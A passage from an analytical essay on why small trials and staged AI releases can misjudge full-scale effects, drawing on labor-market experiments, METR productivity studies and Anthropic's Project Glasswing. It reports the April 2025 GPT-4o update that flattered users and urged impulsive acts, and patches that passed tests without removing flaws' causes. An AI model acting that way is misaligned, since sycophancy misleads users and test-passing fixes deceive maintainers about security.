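At 90 percent, users are hardly better off than before the tool existed, and most of the gap exists because other applicants are worse off. A developer who checked only the gap would still see a useful tool at every stage. The falling hiring rate among users is a better warning, although the developer could easily blame it on a weak job market. At full release there is no comparison group. The group can disappear even earlier if people refuse to go without a tool, a problem that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already had in its research.

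The total number of people hired never changes. Even in the first stage, the users gain one job and the other applicants lose one, so the gain is fully offset from the start. The loss is hard to see because it is spread over 90 people. In a national job market it would be spread over millions, and no trial could detect it.

A large experiment with real applicants leaves open whether a tool that helps some of them would still help if everyone had it. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in the summer of 2021. A random half got software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their résumés, and they were 8 percent more likely to be hired than the rest. In the worst case, where the two groups competed only with each other for a fixed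 number of jobs, the software would have raised one group's chances by about 4 percent and lowered the other's by about 4 percent. Giving it to everyone would then not increase the number of people hired.

Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this crowding out. They expect it to be small because newcomers also compete with established workers, but established workers could then lose the jobs instead. A better reason for optimism is that employers rated the two groups' work almost identically. If clearer résumés help employers judge applicants, better matches could benefit both employers and workers even if the number of jobs stays the same.

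Denmark has tested something close to the applicant example. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave unemployed people personalized information about vacancies, suggestions for other occupations, or both, on a website they had to visit weekly. The experiment included 92,098 people, and the share who received advice varied by area. Where fewer than half received it, those who did worked and earned 8.5 to 9.5 percent more over the following year. Where more than three quarters received it, they did about as well as the control group. (A short summary by the same researchers, IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, puts the gain in the first group of areas at more than 5 percent.)

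The likely reason is that people with similar profiles received similar advice and so applied for the same vacancies. Unlike in the applicant example, people without the advice were not worse off. If anything, they did better where more people received it, because they faced less competition in the occupations they applied to. Averaged over the whole country, the advice had only small effects, which understated the benefit of a small program and overstated the benefit of a national one.

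### Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project

In the 1990s, Canada tested whether a temporary wage supplement would help single parents leave welfare for full-time work. The Self-Sufficiency Project recruited 6,028 volunteers in British Columbia and New Brunswick, nearly all of whom had been on welfare for about a year or more, and offered the supplement to a random half. Those offered it had a year to find a job of at least 30 hours a week. The supplement then paid half the difference between their earnings and a benchmark for up to three years. In British Columbia the benchmark was $37,000 a year, so someone earning $15,000 there would receive another $11,000.

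Lise, Seitz and Smith (2005), in *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs*, asked what would happen if every welfare recipient could get the supplement. They built a model in which people without jobs decide how hard to search, firms decide whether to open vacancies, and the two sides bargain over wages. They fitted the model to the control group and to general labor statistics, using no data on people offered the supplement. They then simulated the experiment and compared the results with the actual outcomes.

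| Effect in British Columbia | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people still on welfare after 12 months | 17.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Fewer people still on welfare after 35 months | 12.3 points | 11.8 points |
| More new recipients staying a year in order to qualify | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which new welfare recipients learned that they could get the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year. The model also predicted this response well, although it had not been fitted to either group that received an offer.

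When Lise and colleagues extended the supplement to everyone on welfare, the benefits disappeared. The employment rate fell slightly, from 90.15 to 89.72 percent. People left welfare about a month sooner on average, but the share of people on welfare rose from 4.05 to 4.36 percent.

Welfare recipients searched harder and took some jobs that people on unemployment insurance would otherwise have found. People on unemployment insurance also had less reason to search as their benefits ran out, because going onto welfare could now lead to a supplement. Firms could pay supplement recipients somewhat less, but the minimum wage limited the saving. Other workers could bargain for higher pay because welfare had become a better alternative. Hiring became less profitable, so firms offered fewer jobs.

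If the supplement affected only the people who received it, it would produce a net gain of about $1.76 million over five years for every 1,000 people in the low-skill labor force. Including everyone's responses turned this gain into a net cost of $1.98 million, an offset share of about 2.1. Most of the difference comes from the value of what people produce, because the first calculation counts every job a welfare recipient takes as a new job, while in the second the total number of jobs falls.

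Small-scale results could even have led the government to choose the wrong version of the program. Lise and colleagues simulated a version that required two years on welfare instead of one. In the small-scale calculation it looked worse than the original, with a gain of $1.15 million instead of $1.76 million. At full scale it was better, with a cost of $0.97 million instead of $1.98 million, because fewer people stayed on welfare to qualify.

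The model's success with the two experiments is good evidence that it captures how welfare recipients respond. But the reversal depends mainly on how firms respond, which neither experiment could test because too few people took part to affect firms. Canada never introduced the supplement for everyone, so nobody can check the full-scale prediction against an actual outcome. The model also did not closely reproduce the New Brunswick results, and the full-scale analysis leaves that province out. The reversal held when Lise and colleagues changed their assumptions about how much people value future income and how burdensome it is to search for work. Still, the analysis is better evidence that a program can fail after a successful trial than that this program would have failed.

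### How large the difference can be

An equilibrium effect is a change in prices, queues, competition or norms that appears only when many people adopt something. For example, a college subsidy for a hundred students is too small to change graduates' wages, but a national subsidy produces enough graduates to lower their wages relative to other workers, which makes college less attractive.

Heckman and colleagues simulated a $500 increase in US tuition subsidies. With wages fixed, as small-scale studies assume, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46 percent. Some people who would have gone to college without the increase no longer did, because a degree was worth less and their taxes were higher. No group could have served as a valid comparison, because the subsidy changed wages even for people whose choices stayed the same.

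An experiment in Illinois offered unemployed people a $500 reemployment bonus if they found work quickly. Davidson and Woodbury, in *From Social Experiment to Program*, used a model to estimate how many of the resulting jobs would come at other workers' expense. In the most realistic version of their model, people who responded to the bonus gained 415 jobs for every 100,000 people in the labor force, while others, including people who were offered the bonus but ignored it, lost 315.

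This estimate depends on the model. Under simpler assumptions, other workers lost only 39 jobs for every 100 gained, and Lise and colleagues cite a range of 30 to 60 percent from earlier work by the same economists. An even earlier version, Davidson and Woodbury's *The Displacement Effect of Reemployment Bonus Programs* (1990), concluded that displacement was "small to nonexistent", mainly because people searching harder would also fill vacant jobs.

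The table compares the four programs. Only the Danish result is a measured difference between small and large programs.

| Program | Small-scale benefit | Full-scale benefit | Offset share | Full-scale evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reemployment bonus | 415 jobs | 100 jobs | 0.76 | model |
| Tuition subsidy | 5.3 percent more attendance | 0.46 percent more | 0.91 | model |
| Danish job advice | about 9 percent higher earnings | about none | about 1 | experiment |
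| Self-Sufficiency Project | $1.76 million gain | $1.98 million cost | 2.1 | model |

These values are not typical of AI systems. All four programs concern jobs or wages, where people compete directly, and economists may be more likely to study full-scale effects when they expect large ones.

### When early users differ from later ones

Early users may be more enthusiastic or more skilled than later users, and a developer may start with the customers most likely to do well. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5 percent of its outputs. The first 5 percent of users are specialists who catch 80 percent of these errors, while everyone else catches 40 percent. In the first stage, 1 percent of outputs contain an error that the user misses. After full release, 2.9 percent do, if everyone uses the system equally often.

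Nobody in this example changed their behavior, so the increase is not adaptation. But a developer who saw the error rate nearly triple could easily conclude that users had grown careless. Conversely, if later users were more skilled, their better results could hide a real decline in checking among early users.

Early users can also benefit less than later ones. In the résumé experiment, the software mainly improved the writing of people who had been weak writers. If strong writers had adopted it first, early results would have understated its effect on writing quality. Lise and colleagues cite evidence that relying on volunteers made the Self-Sufficiency Project look less effective than it was.

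Choosing the first users at random from everyone who will eventually get the system removes this bias, but choosing at random among volunteers does not, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. If the early group includes at least some people of each kind, the developer can measure results for each kind separately and weight each result by that kind's share of the eventual users. This weighting corrects for differences the developer has recorded, such as occupation or experience, but not for unrecorded ones, such as enthusiasm. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that differences between groups of users can also be an early sign of unequal effects on society.

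Releasing a system can also change who uses it. Some Canadians stayed on welfare longer to qualify for the supplement. The first experiment could not detect this because it recruited only people who had already been on welfare for a year, so measuring it took a second experiment. Davidson and Woodbury cite a prediction that a permanent reemployment bonus would lead 7 to 12 percent more people to claim unemployment insurance. Most of the additional claimants would have found work quickly anyway, so the program would cost more without creating more jobs. Similarly, a trial of an AI legal assistant among people who already file claims would leave out those who file only because the assistant exists.

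### When responses take longer than the test

Uber sets the fares for its rides, while its drivers decide how many hours to work. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, used fare changes in 36 US cities between June 2014 and January 2017 to follow drivers' earnings week by week. (Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber.)

In the first week after a 10 percent fare increase, drivers earned about 6 percent more per hour. The higher pay led them to work more hours, but passengers wanted fewer rides at the higher price, so drivers spent more of their time waiting. By week eight the gain had shrunk to about 1 percent, and later estimates were not distinguishable from zero. In the long run, a 10 percent fare increase reduced the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers by about 7 percent, and reduced the average surge multiplier, which raises fares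 when demand is high, by about 2 percent. Together, these changes canceled nearly all of the increase.

A four-week test would have been misleading. If the gain shrank steadily between the first week and the eighth, the test would have shown drivers earning an average of 4 to 5 percent more per hour, and Uber could have concluded that higher fares raise hourly pay. A twelve-week test would have shown no clear gain in its final month, but Uber would still have reported a gain of 2 to 3 percent if it had averaged all twelve weeks.

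The same short test, run in the first week, would have made the change look worse for passengers than it was. At first they paid more for the same service. Drivers then spent more time waiting for rides, so more cars were free nearby and passengers' waits fell by about 6 percent. The shorter waits only partly made up for the higher price.

Uber changed fares for whole cities, so the gain faded because time passed, not because a growing share of drivers received higher fares. If Uber had instead paid a bonus to 1 percent of drivers, their extra hours would hardly have affected how long drivers waited for ride requests. Their gain could have lasted for a year, and a longer test would only have made Uber more confident in the wrong conclusion that the gain would also last if every driver received the bonus.

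How long a response takes can also depend on what people expect. In Heckman and colleagues' simulation, students who foresaw the fall in graduates' wages hardly responded to the subsidy even at first, while those who expected wages to stay the same initially enrolled at close to the rate small-scale estimates predict. If real students also expect wages to stay the same, even a nationwide program could seem to match its trial results until the additional graduates started looking for work.

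A test must last long enough for people and other systems to complete most of their adjustment. If a fixed fraction q of the remaining adjustment is left after each period, q^n of the original amount is left after n periods. In the model of AI trading described earlier, q was about 0.72 near the final state, so 90 percent of the adjustment would take seven rounds of retraining, or 21 months at one round every three months. A developer that widens access every month would start new responses long before the old ones had finished.

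Steady results for several weeks suggest that the fast responses are over, but they provide little evidence about slow ones. Companies may take years to change whom they hire or train, and the first few months may show no sign of that change.

### Why full release can also work better than the trial

Some systems become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose an AI scheduling assistant saves ten minutes per meeting, but only when both people use it. In a trial where 10 percent of a company's staff have it and meet colleagues at random, a user saves one minute per meeting on average. When everyone has it, a user saves ten minutes. The trial underestimates the benefit per user by a factor of ten, which is an offset share of −9.

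People may also need time to learn about something new or trust it. In the Illinois experiment, Davidson and Woodbury estimate that 49 percent of the people offered a bonus searched harder because of it. They think the share could be higher in a permanent program, since surveys suggested some people had not understood or believed the offer. In their model, raising the share to 55 percent increases the net gain from 100 to 213 jobs per 100,000 people. Other workers then lose 64 jobs, instead of 76, for every 100 gained, because harder searching fills more vacancies.

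Helpful spillovers can make an AI tool look less effective in a trial than it is. If the tool improves its users' work by 10 percent, and colleagues in the comparison group copy some of their methods and improve by 4 percent, the measured gain is only 6 percent. Equilibrium effects can also be favorable. Lise and colleagues cite a model of Swedish adult education in which the full-scale effects were 1.5 to 2 times as large as the small-scale ones.

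A developer can't correct for scale by reducing every trial result by a standard amount. Competition for a fixed number of jobs usually shrinks the benefit, while a tool that people use together may improve as it spreads. The developer has to know which of these effects applies, and sometimes both do.

### When a small rollout is a good guide

A small rollout is a good test of a full-scale one when people use the system separately and don't compete over what it provides. An app that reads printed text aloud to a blind person doesn't become less accurate when a million other people use it. If the developer chooses the first users at random from the people who will eventually have the app, and gives them time to get used to it, their results should predict everyone else's fairly well.

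Even where people compete, a full release may be too small for its effects to differ from those in a trial. If a hiring tool will only ever reach 1 percent of applicants, a trial with 1 percent of applicants already measures its full-scale effect on them. Similarly, Heckman and colleagues argue that if only a negligible number of people who are undecided about college change their minds, wages stay the same and small-scale estimates of what they gain are correct.

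The assumptions can also hold for one outcome of a system and fail for another. A small rollout of a résumé tool can show how often it invents a qualification, provided the early users have typical work histories and check the text as carefully as later users will. That rate does not depend on how many other applicants have the tool, but the tool's effect on a user's chance of finding work does. The same rollout could therefore measure the rate accurately and give a badly wrong estimate of the effect on finding work.

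## What staged releases and field trials of AI have shown

Developers release an AI system in stages to learn how it works in real use while its faults affect only a few people, and to give everyone else time to prepare before the wider release. These purposes can conflict, because people who prepare well change the conditions that the developer measures at the next stage.

Suppose attackers with a new AI system could break into 100 of 1,000 companies. The developer first gives the system only to the companies' security teams, who repair the weaknesses at 60 of the 100. When everyone gets the system, attackers break into 40 companies. Because of the repairs, a forecast based on the first stage would have been far too high. But a developer who looked only at the 40 break-ins would underestimate the danger to companies that had no warning, and might give less notice before releasing the next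 system.

### Time to prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how people can prepare for advanced AI through societal adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who can get it. This is behavioral adaptation that protects people, and much of it takes deliberate planning. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to sensitive files. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognize such emails (defense), or keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

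Bernardi and colleagues distinguish staged release, which changes who can get a system, from measures that improve how well others cope with it. Staged release can give others time to adapt, but the researchers expect limits on access to become harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper to develop. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Holding a system back can therefore delay general availability only until others build something similar.

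In an early staged release, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample text from all four sizes so that researchers could work on detecting machine-written text before the largest version was available. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the model's power, not the number of users. Misuse of a small version was only indirect evidence of what people would do with the largest.

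### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed datasets and ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and measured how they reacted. The dataset results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked flattery. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' reactions.

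The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Most of this failure came from poor measurement. The update flattered people from the first day, before they had time to change how they used the model, and a test that asked the model to comment on bad ideas could probably have caught it. The A/B test measured users' approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, so the test partly measured what the training had encouraged. A larger A/B test with the same measures could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

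Adaptation probably played a smaller part. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This made the same fault more serious, because a flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone polishing a birthday speech. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This also suggests adaptation, but three or four days of use was too short a time to show any.

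OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat it as a reason to block a release, and consider an opt-in trial phase. The new tests address the failure most directly. An opt-in phase would bring more detailed comments, but only from volunteers, who may not be typical users.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The nonprofit METR has run two trials of how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the second trial unreliable because many developers had become so used to AI that they did not want to work without it, even for a study.

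Both trials used the same method. Developers working on their own open-source projects listed the tasks they intended to do. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task, and they recorded how long each one took. The first trial ran from February to June 2025. The second began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The table gives the results from METR (2026).

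| Trial | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $150 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | $50 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | $50 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, because some tasks and developers were missing from the data. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part.

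Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two, which is 22 percent overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5 percent.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look quicker than it was. Recorded times were doubtful when developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

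All of this suggests that the trial understated the time AI saved. The direction of the bias is not certain, because developers held back tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial they overestimated its effect by an average of 40 percentage points. But a developer who expects AI to save 18 hours out of 20 could be badly wrong and still save a lot of time.

Lower pay could also explain why developers withheld tasks. A developer might give up AI for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay fell and AI improved between the two trials, so the results cannot separate the two effects. METR could separate them by offering the higher rate to a random half of its participants. The direction of the bias depends little on the cause, because either way the trial loses the people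 least willing to give up AI and the tasks they least want to do without it.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives some idea of how much this selection could hide. Using assumptions chosen to favor a large effect, it estimates a speedup of about 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent in METR's data as a whole. Even the higher figure is far below the gains that many developers report for themselves. The estimate extrapolates from tasks that developers submitted, so it could miss an unusually large benefit on tasks they did not submit.

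### Measuring the effect in other ways

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but by the median estimates, their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

METR had expected this difference, because AI leads people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. This induced demand makes speed a misleading measure of value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the dashboard was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, AI appears to have saved nine hours, but the gain was worth only one. Some of the tasks that developers held back from the trial may have been of this kind. If so, leaving them out distorted the estimate of speed more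 than the estimate of value.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

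Records of actual work give a less subjective measure, but interpreting them still requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR considers a soft upper limit on the real gain.

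METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a more controlled design. The pilot randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because the pilot compares two models, it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also removes participants' choice of what to work on, which is one of the main things that changes when people get a better model.

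To assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR used internal evidence instead of running a trial. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

Studying whole firms can reveal effects that trials of individual tasks miss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. METR's trials recorded how long a task took the developer,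 but not how much work it created for a reviewer. Because firms choose when to adopt AI, this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one, but it measures something closer to a system-level outcome.

### Project Glasswing

Review also became the bottleneck in the best-documented staged release of 2026, that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release the model generally and would instead give it to organizations that could use it to protect important software before attackers had anything similar.

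The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. But people could not verify, report and fix flaws as fast as the newer model found them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

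Testing the model alone could not have measured this limit, because it depends on how many people are available to make repairs. A small trial might not have revealed it either, because it would have produced too few reports to overwhelm maintainers.

Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, including operators of power, water and health services. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and it set out to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The first stage had served both purposes of a staged release, because Anthropic had learned that fixing flaws was the bottleneck and some defenders had begun to prepare.

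### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table shows the totals on November 2, 2026.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the models, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

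Not all of the reported flaws have been confirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer fixes, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) states that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

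KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard includes any reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The choice of count greatly changes the trend. VulnCheck reports only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 it showed in September, when Garrity (2026) examined it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

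Even the higher count is only 12 percent of the flaws reported. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458, and the models keep finding new ones. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of these reports are wrong or concern flaws that maintainers do not consider worth fixing. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had nine still to assess. The models also tend to overstate how serious a flaw is. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

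Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick checks every finding from its own AI-assisted search and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them, or 80 percent. That is a far higher rate than Glasswing's, but Glasswing has led to more fixes, with 629. The fair comparison is fixes per hour of maintainers' work, which neither project publishes.

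The dashboard also omits much of the work Glasswing was meant to support because, as KIberblick points out, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without telling anyone. Companies that fix their own code seem to move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available Claude model. The shortage of repair capacity is therefore most serious where one group finds the flaws and another, often unpaid, has to fix them.

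AI could relieve the shortage by writing the fixes, and many Glasswing partners already use it for this. However, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged. The models often blocked only some ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The study used six complicated, high-impact flaws, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

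Maintainers have begun to adapt as well. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many reports. Attackers can read them too. A forecast from April that assumed maintainers would keep handling reports in private would now be partly out of date.

### What a stage without attackers can show

Giving a model only to defenders shows how many flaws it finds, how many are real and how quickly people repair them. It cannot show how many people would use the model to attack, what they would target, or how they would respond to better defenses, because would-be attackers do not have access. The partners are also unusual among defenders because most have large security teams. A small hospital or a town's water company may take months to install a fix that someone else has written.

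VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could also mean that fixes arrived before attackers could act, or that few attackers had tools as good as the model that found the flaws. The second stage of the example with 1,000 companies is ambiguous in the same way, because 40 break-ins could mean a weak system or a well-prepared group of companies. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare attacks on software that defenders had scanned with attacks on similar software they had not scanned.

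On June 9, about two months after the project began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is a different model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests, including many about cybersecurity, to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a small group of defenders received Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. Public use of Fable 5 can therefore show how well the safeguards work, but not what would happen without them. Export controls also interrupted access to both models for about two weeks from mid-June (Fortune, 2026), so use in the first month was not normal.

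This sequence is also one of the clearer cases of a safeguard leading to wider release. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could offer such capable models to everyone, and it released one after adding them. Nobody has measured the harm with and without the wider release, so it is unknown whether that release offset any of the safeguards' benefit.

The two-month head start was shorter than the 90 days security researchers usually give maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing could still have been within that period when Fable 5 came out. The safeguards gave defenders more time, but only until someone bypassed them or another developer released a similar model without them.

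In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI, including deploying powerful models in stages. At least 91 percent of the experts considered every measure technically feasible, but staged deployment was not among the eight that the study identified as priorities. The ratings are opinions about measures carried out well and do not show how staged deployment has worked in practice.

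A staged release can help a developer detect a problem while it affects few people, but some risks appear only at scale. Suppose one person in 10,000 wants to misuse a system. A first stage with 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably include none of them, while a release to a million people would include about 100. A malicious user who did get early access would have good reason to behave until the developer stopped watching so closely. Vetting the first users makes that stage safer, but it excludes the people whose behavior the developer most needs to learn about.

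Reports of incidents after release do include such people. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent of the experts surveyed agreed that sharing reports of incidents and security threats would be effective, making it one of the most highly rated measures.

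## When adaptation can be predicted and how to measure it

Test results are most likely to still hold when a system is widely used if people have little opportunity or reason to adapt to it, or if evaluators already know how people will adapt. The table lists five conditions that evaluators can check. Its examples are judgments about typical uses.

| Condition | How to check it | AI use that probably meets it | AI use that probably does not |
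|---|---|---|---|
| Use is capped or near its ceiling | Compare current use with the most there could be | A bank's fraud model that already checks every card payment | A tool that writes marketing emails |
| Users do not notice the change, or gain nothing by responding | Ask users to guess which version they have, and compare their behavior | A fix for a rare error in medical dictation | A coding agent advertised as safe to leave unsupervised |
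| One user's outcome does not depend on how many others have the system | Vary the share of people who have it | Live captions for deaf people | A tool that writes applications for scarce apartments |
| Responses finish within one stage of the rollout | Track behavior until it levels off | A phone keyboard's word suggestions | An AI tutor for medical students |
| A close precedent shows how strongly people respond | Use the precedent to predict a case it was not fitted to | Cheaper robotaxi rides | An AI companion for lonely people |

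A system can meet one condition and fail another. The bank can check at most all of its payments, but criminals may change their methods once the model starts catching them.

A ceiling on use is helpful because it limits how much use can grow, even if nobody can predict the growth. If current use is a share k of the maximum, it can grow by a factor of at most 1/k. Total harm then falls as long as harm per use falls by a fraction greater than 1 − k. Suppose a hospital already runs an AI system on 90 percent of its scans, and a new version makes 15 percent fewer errors per scan. Even if the hospital extends it to every scan, total errors fall by about 6 percent. This assumes that the hospital doesn't order more scans and that doctors check the results as carefully as before.

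To find out whether users notice a change, a developer can give a random half of them the new version without announcing it, then ask everyone to guess which version they have. If users are right only about half the time and the two groups behave alike, they probably haven't noticed the change.

Some AI uses have precedents. Passengers' response to fares on human-driven services is a reasonable starting point for predicting their response to robotaxis, and the chauffeur experiments serve the same purpose for private self-driving cars. But a precedent may cover only one of the responses that matter. The model of Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project predicted how welfare recipients would respond in two experiments, while its predictions about firms remained untested.

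### From a test result to a range

When these conditions fail, an evaluator can still work out how large a response would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a debt collection company sends 50,000 letters a month, and 2 percent, or 1,000, go to people who don't owe the money. In a test, an AI system that matches debts to people and writes the letters gets 0.8 percent wrong, so the company expects 400 wrongful demands a month. But the system makes each letter cheaper, so the company may send more. It may also pursue older debts with less reliable records, and its staff may check fewer letters.

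| Response | Letters a month | Error rate | Wrongful demands | Change from today | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 0.8 percent | 400 | 60 percent fewer | 0 |
| Low | 60,000 | 0.8 percent | 480 | 52 percent fewer | 0.13 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1.0 percent | 900 | 10 percent fewer | 0.83 |
| High | 150,000 | 1.2 percent | 1,800 | 80 percent more | 2.33 |

The low figures might come from a short trial and the middle ones from other collectors that have automated their letters. The high figure for letters might be the number of debts the company owns.

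The verdict changes when the responses multiply the expected total by 2.5, which brings it back to 1,000. In general, this break-even value is

1 ÷ (1 − e)

where e is the reduction that the test found, as a fraction. If the decision requires a reduction of at least d, the value is (1 − d) ÷ (1 − e). A regulator that insisted on 30 percent fewer wrongful demands would therefore change its verdict at 1.75, which rules out the middle case.

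At the tested error rate of 0.8 percent, the company could send up to 125,000 letters a month before wrongful demands returned to their old level. If the error rate were 1.2 percent, this break-even volume would be about 83,000. An evaluator can also express the break-even point as an elasticity of letter volume with respect to cost and compare it with precedents. If the cost of a letter falls from $5 to $1 and the error rate stays at 0.8 percent, the break-even point is a 2.5-fold increase in letters, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.57.

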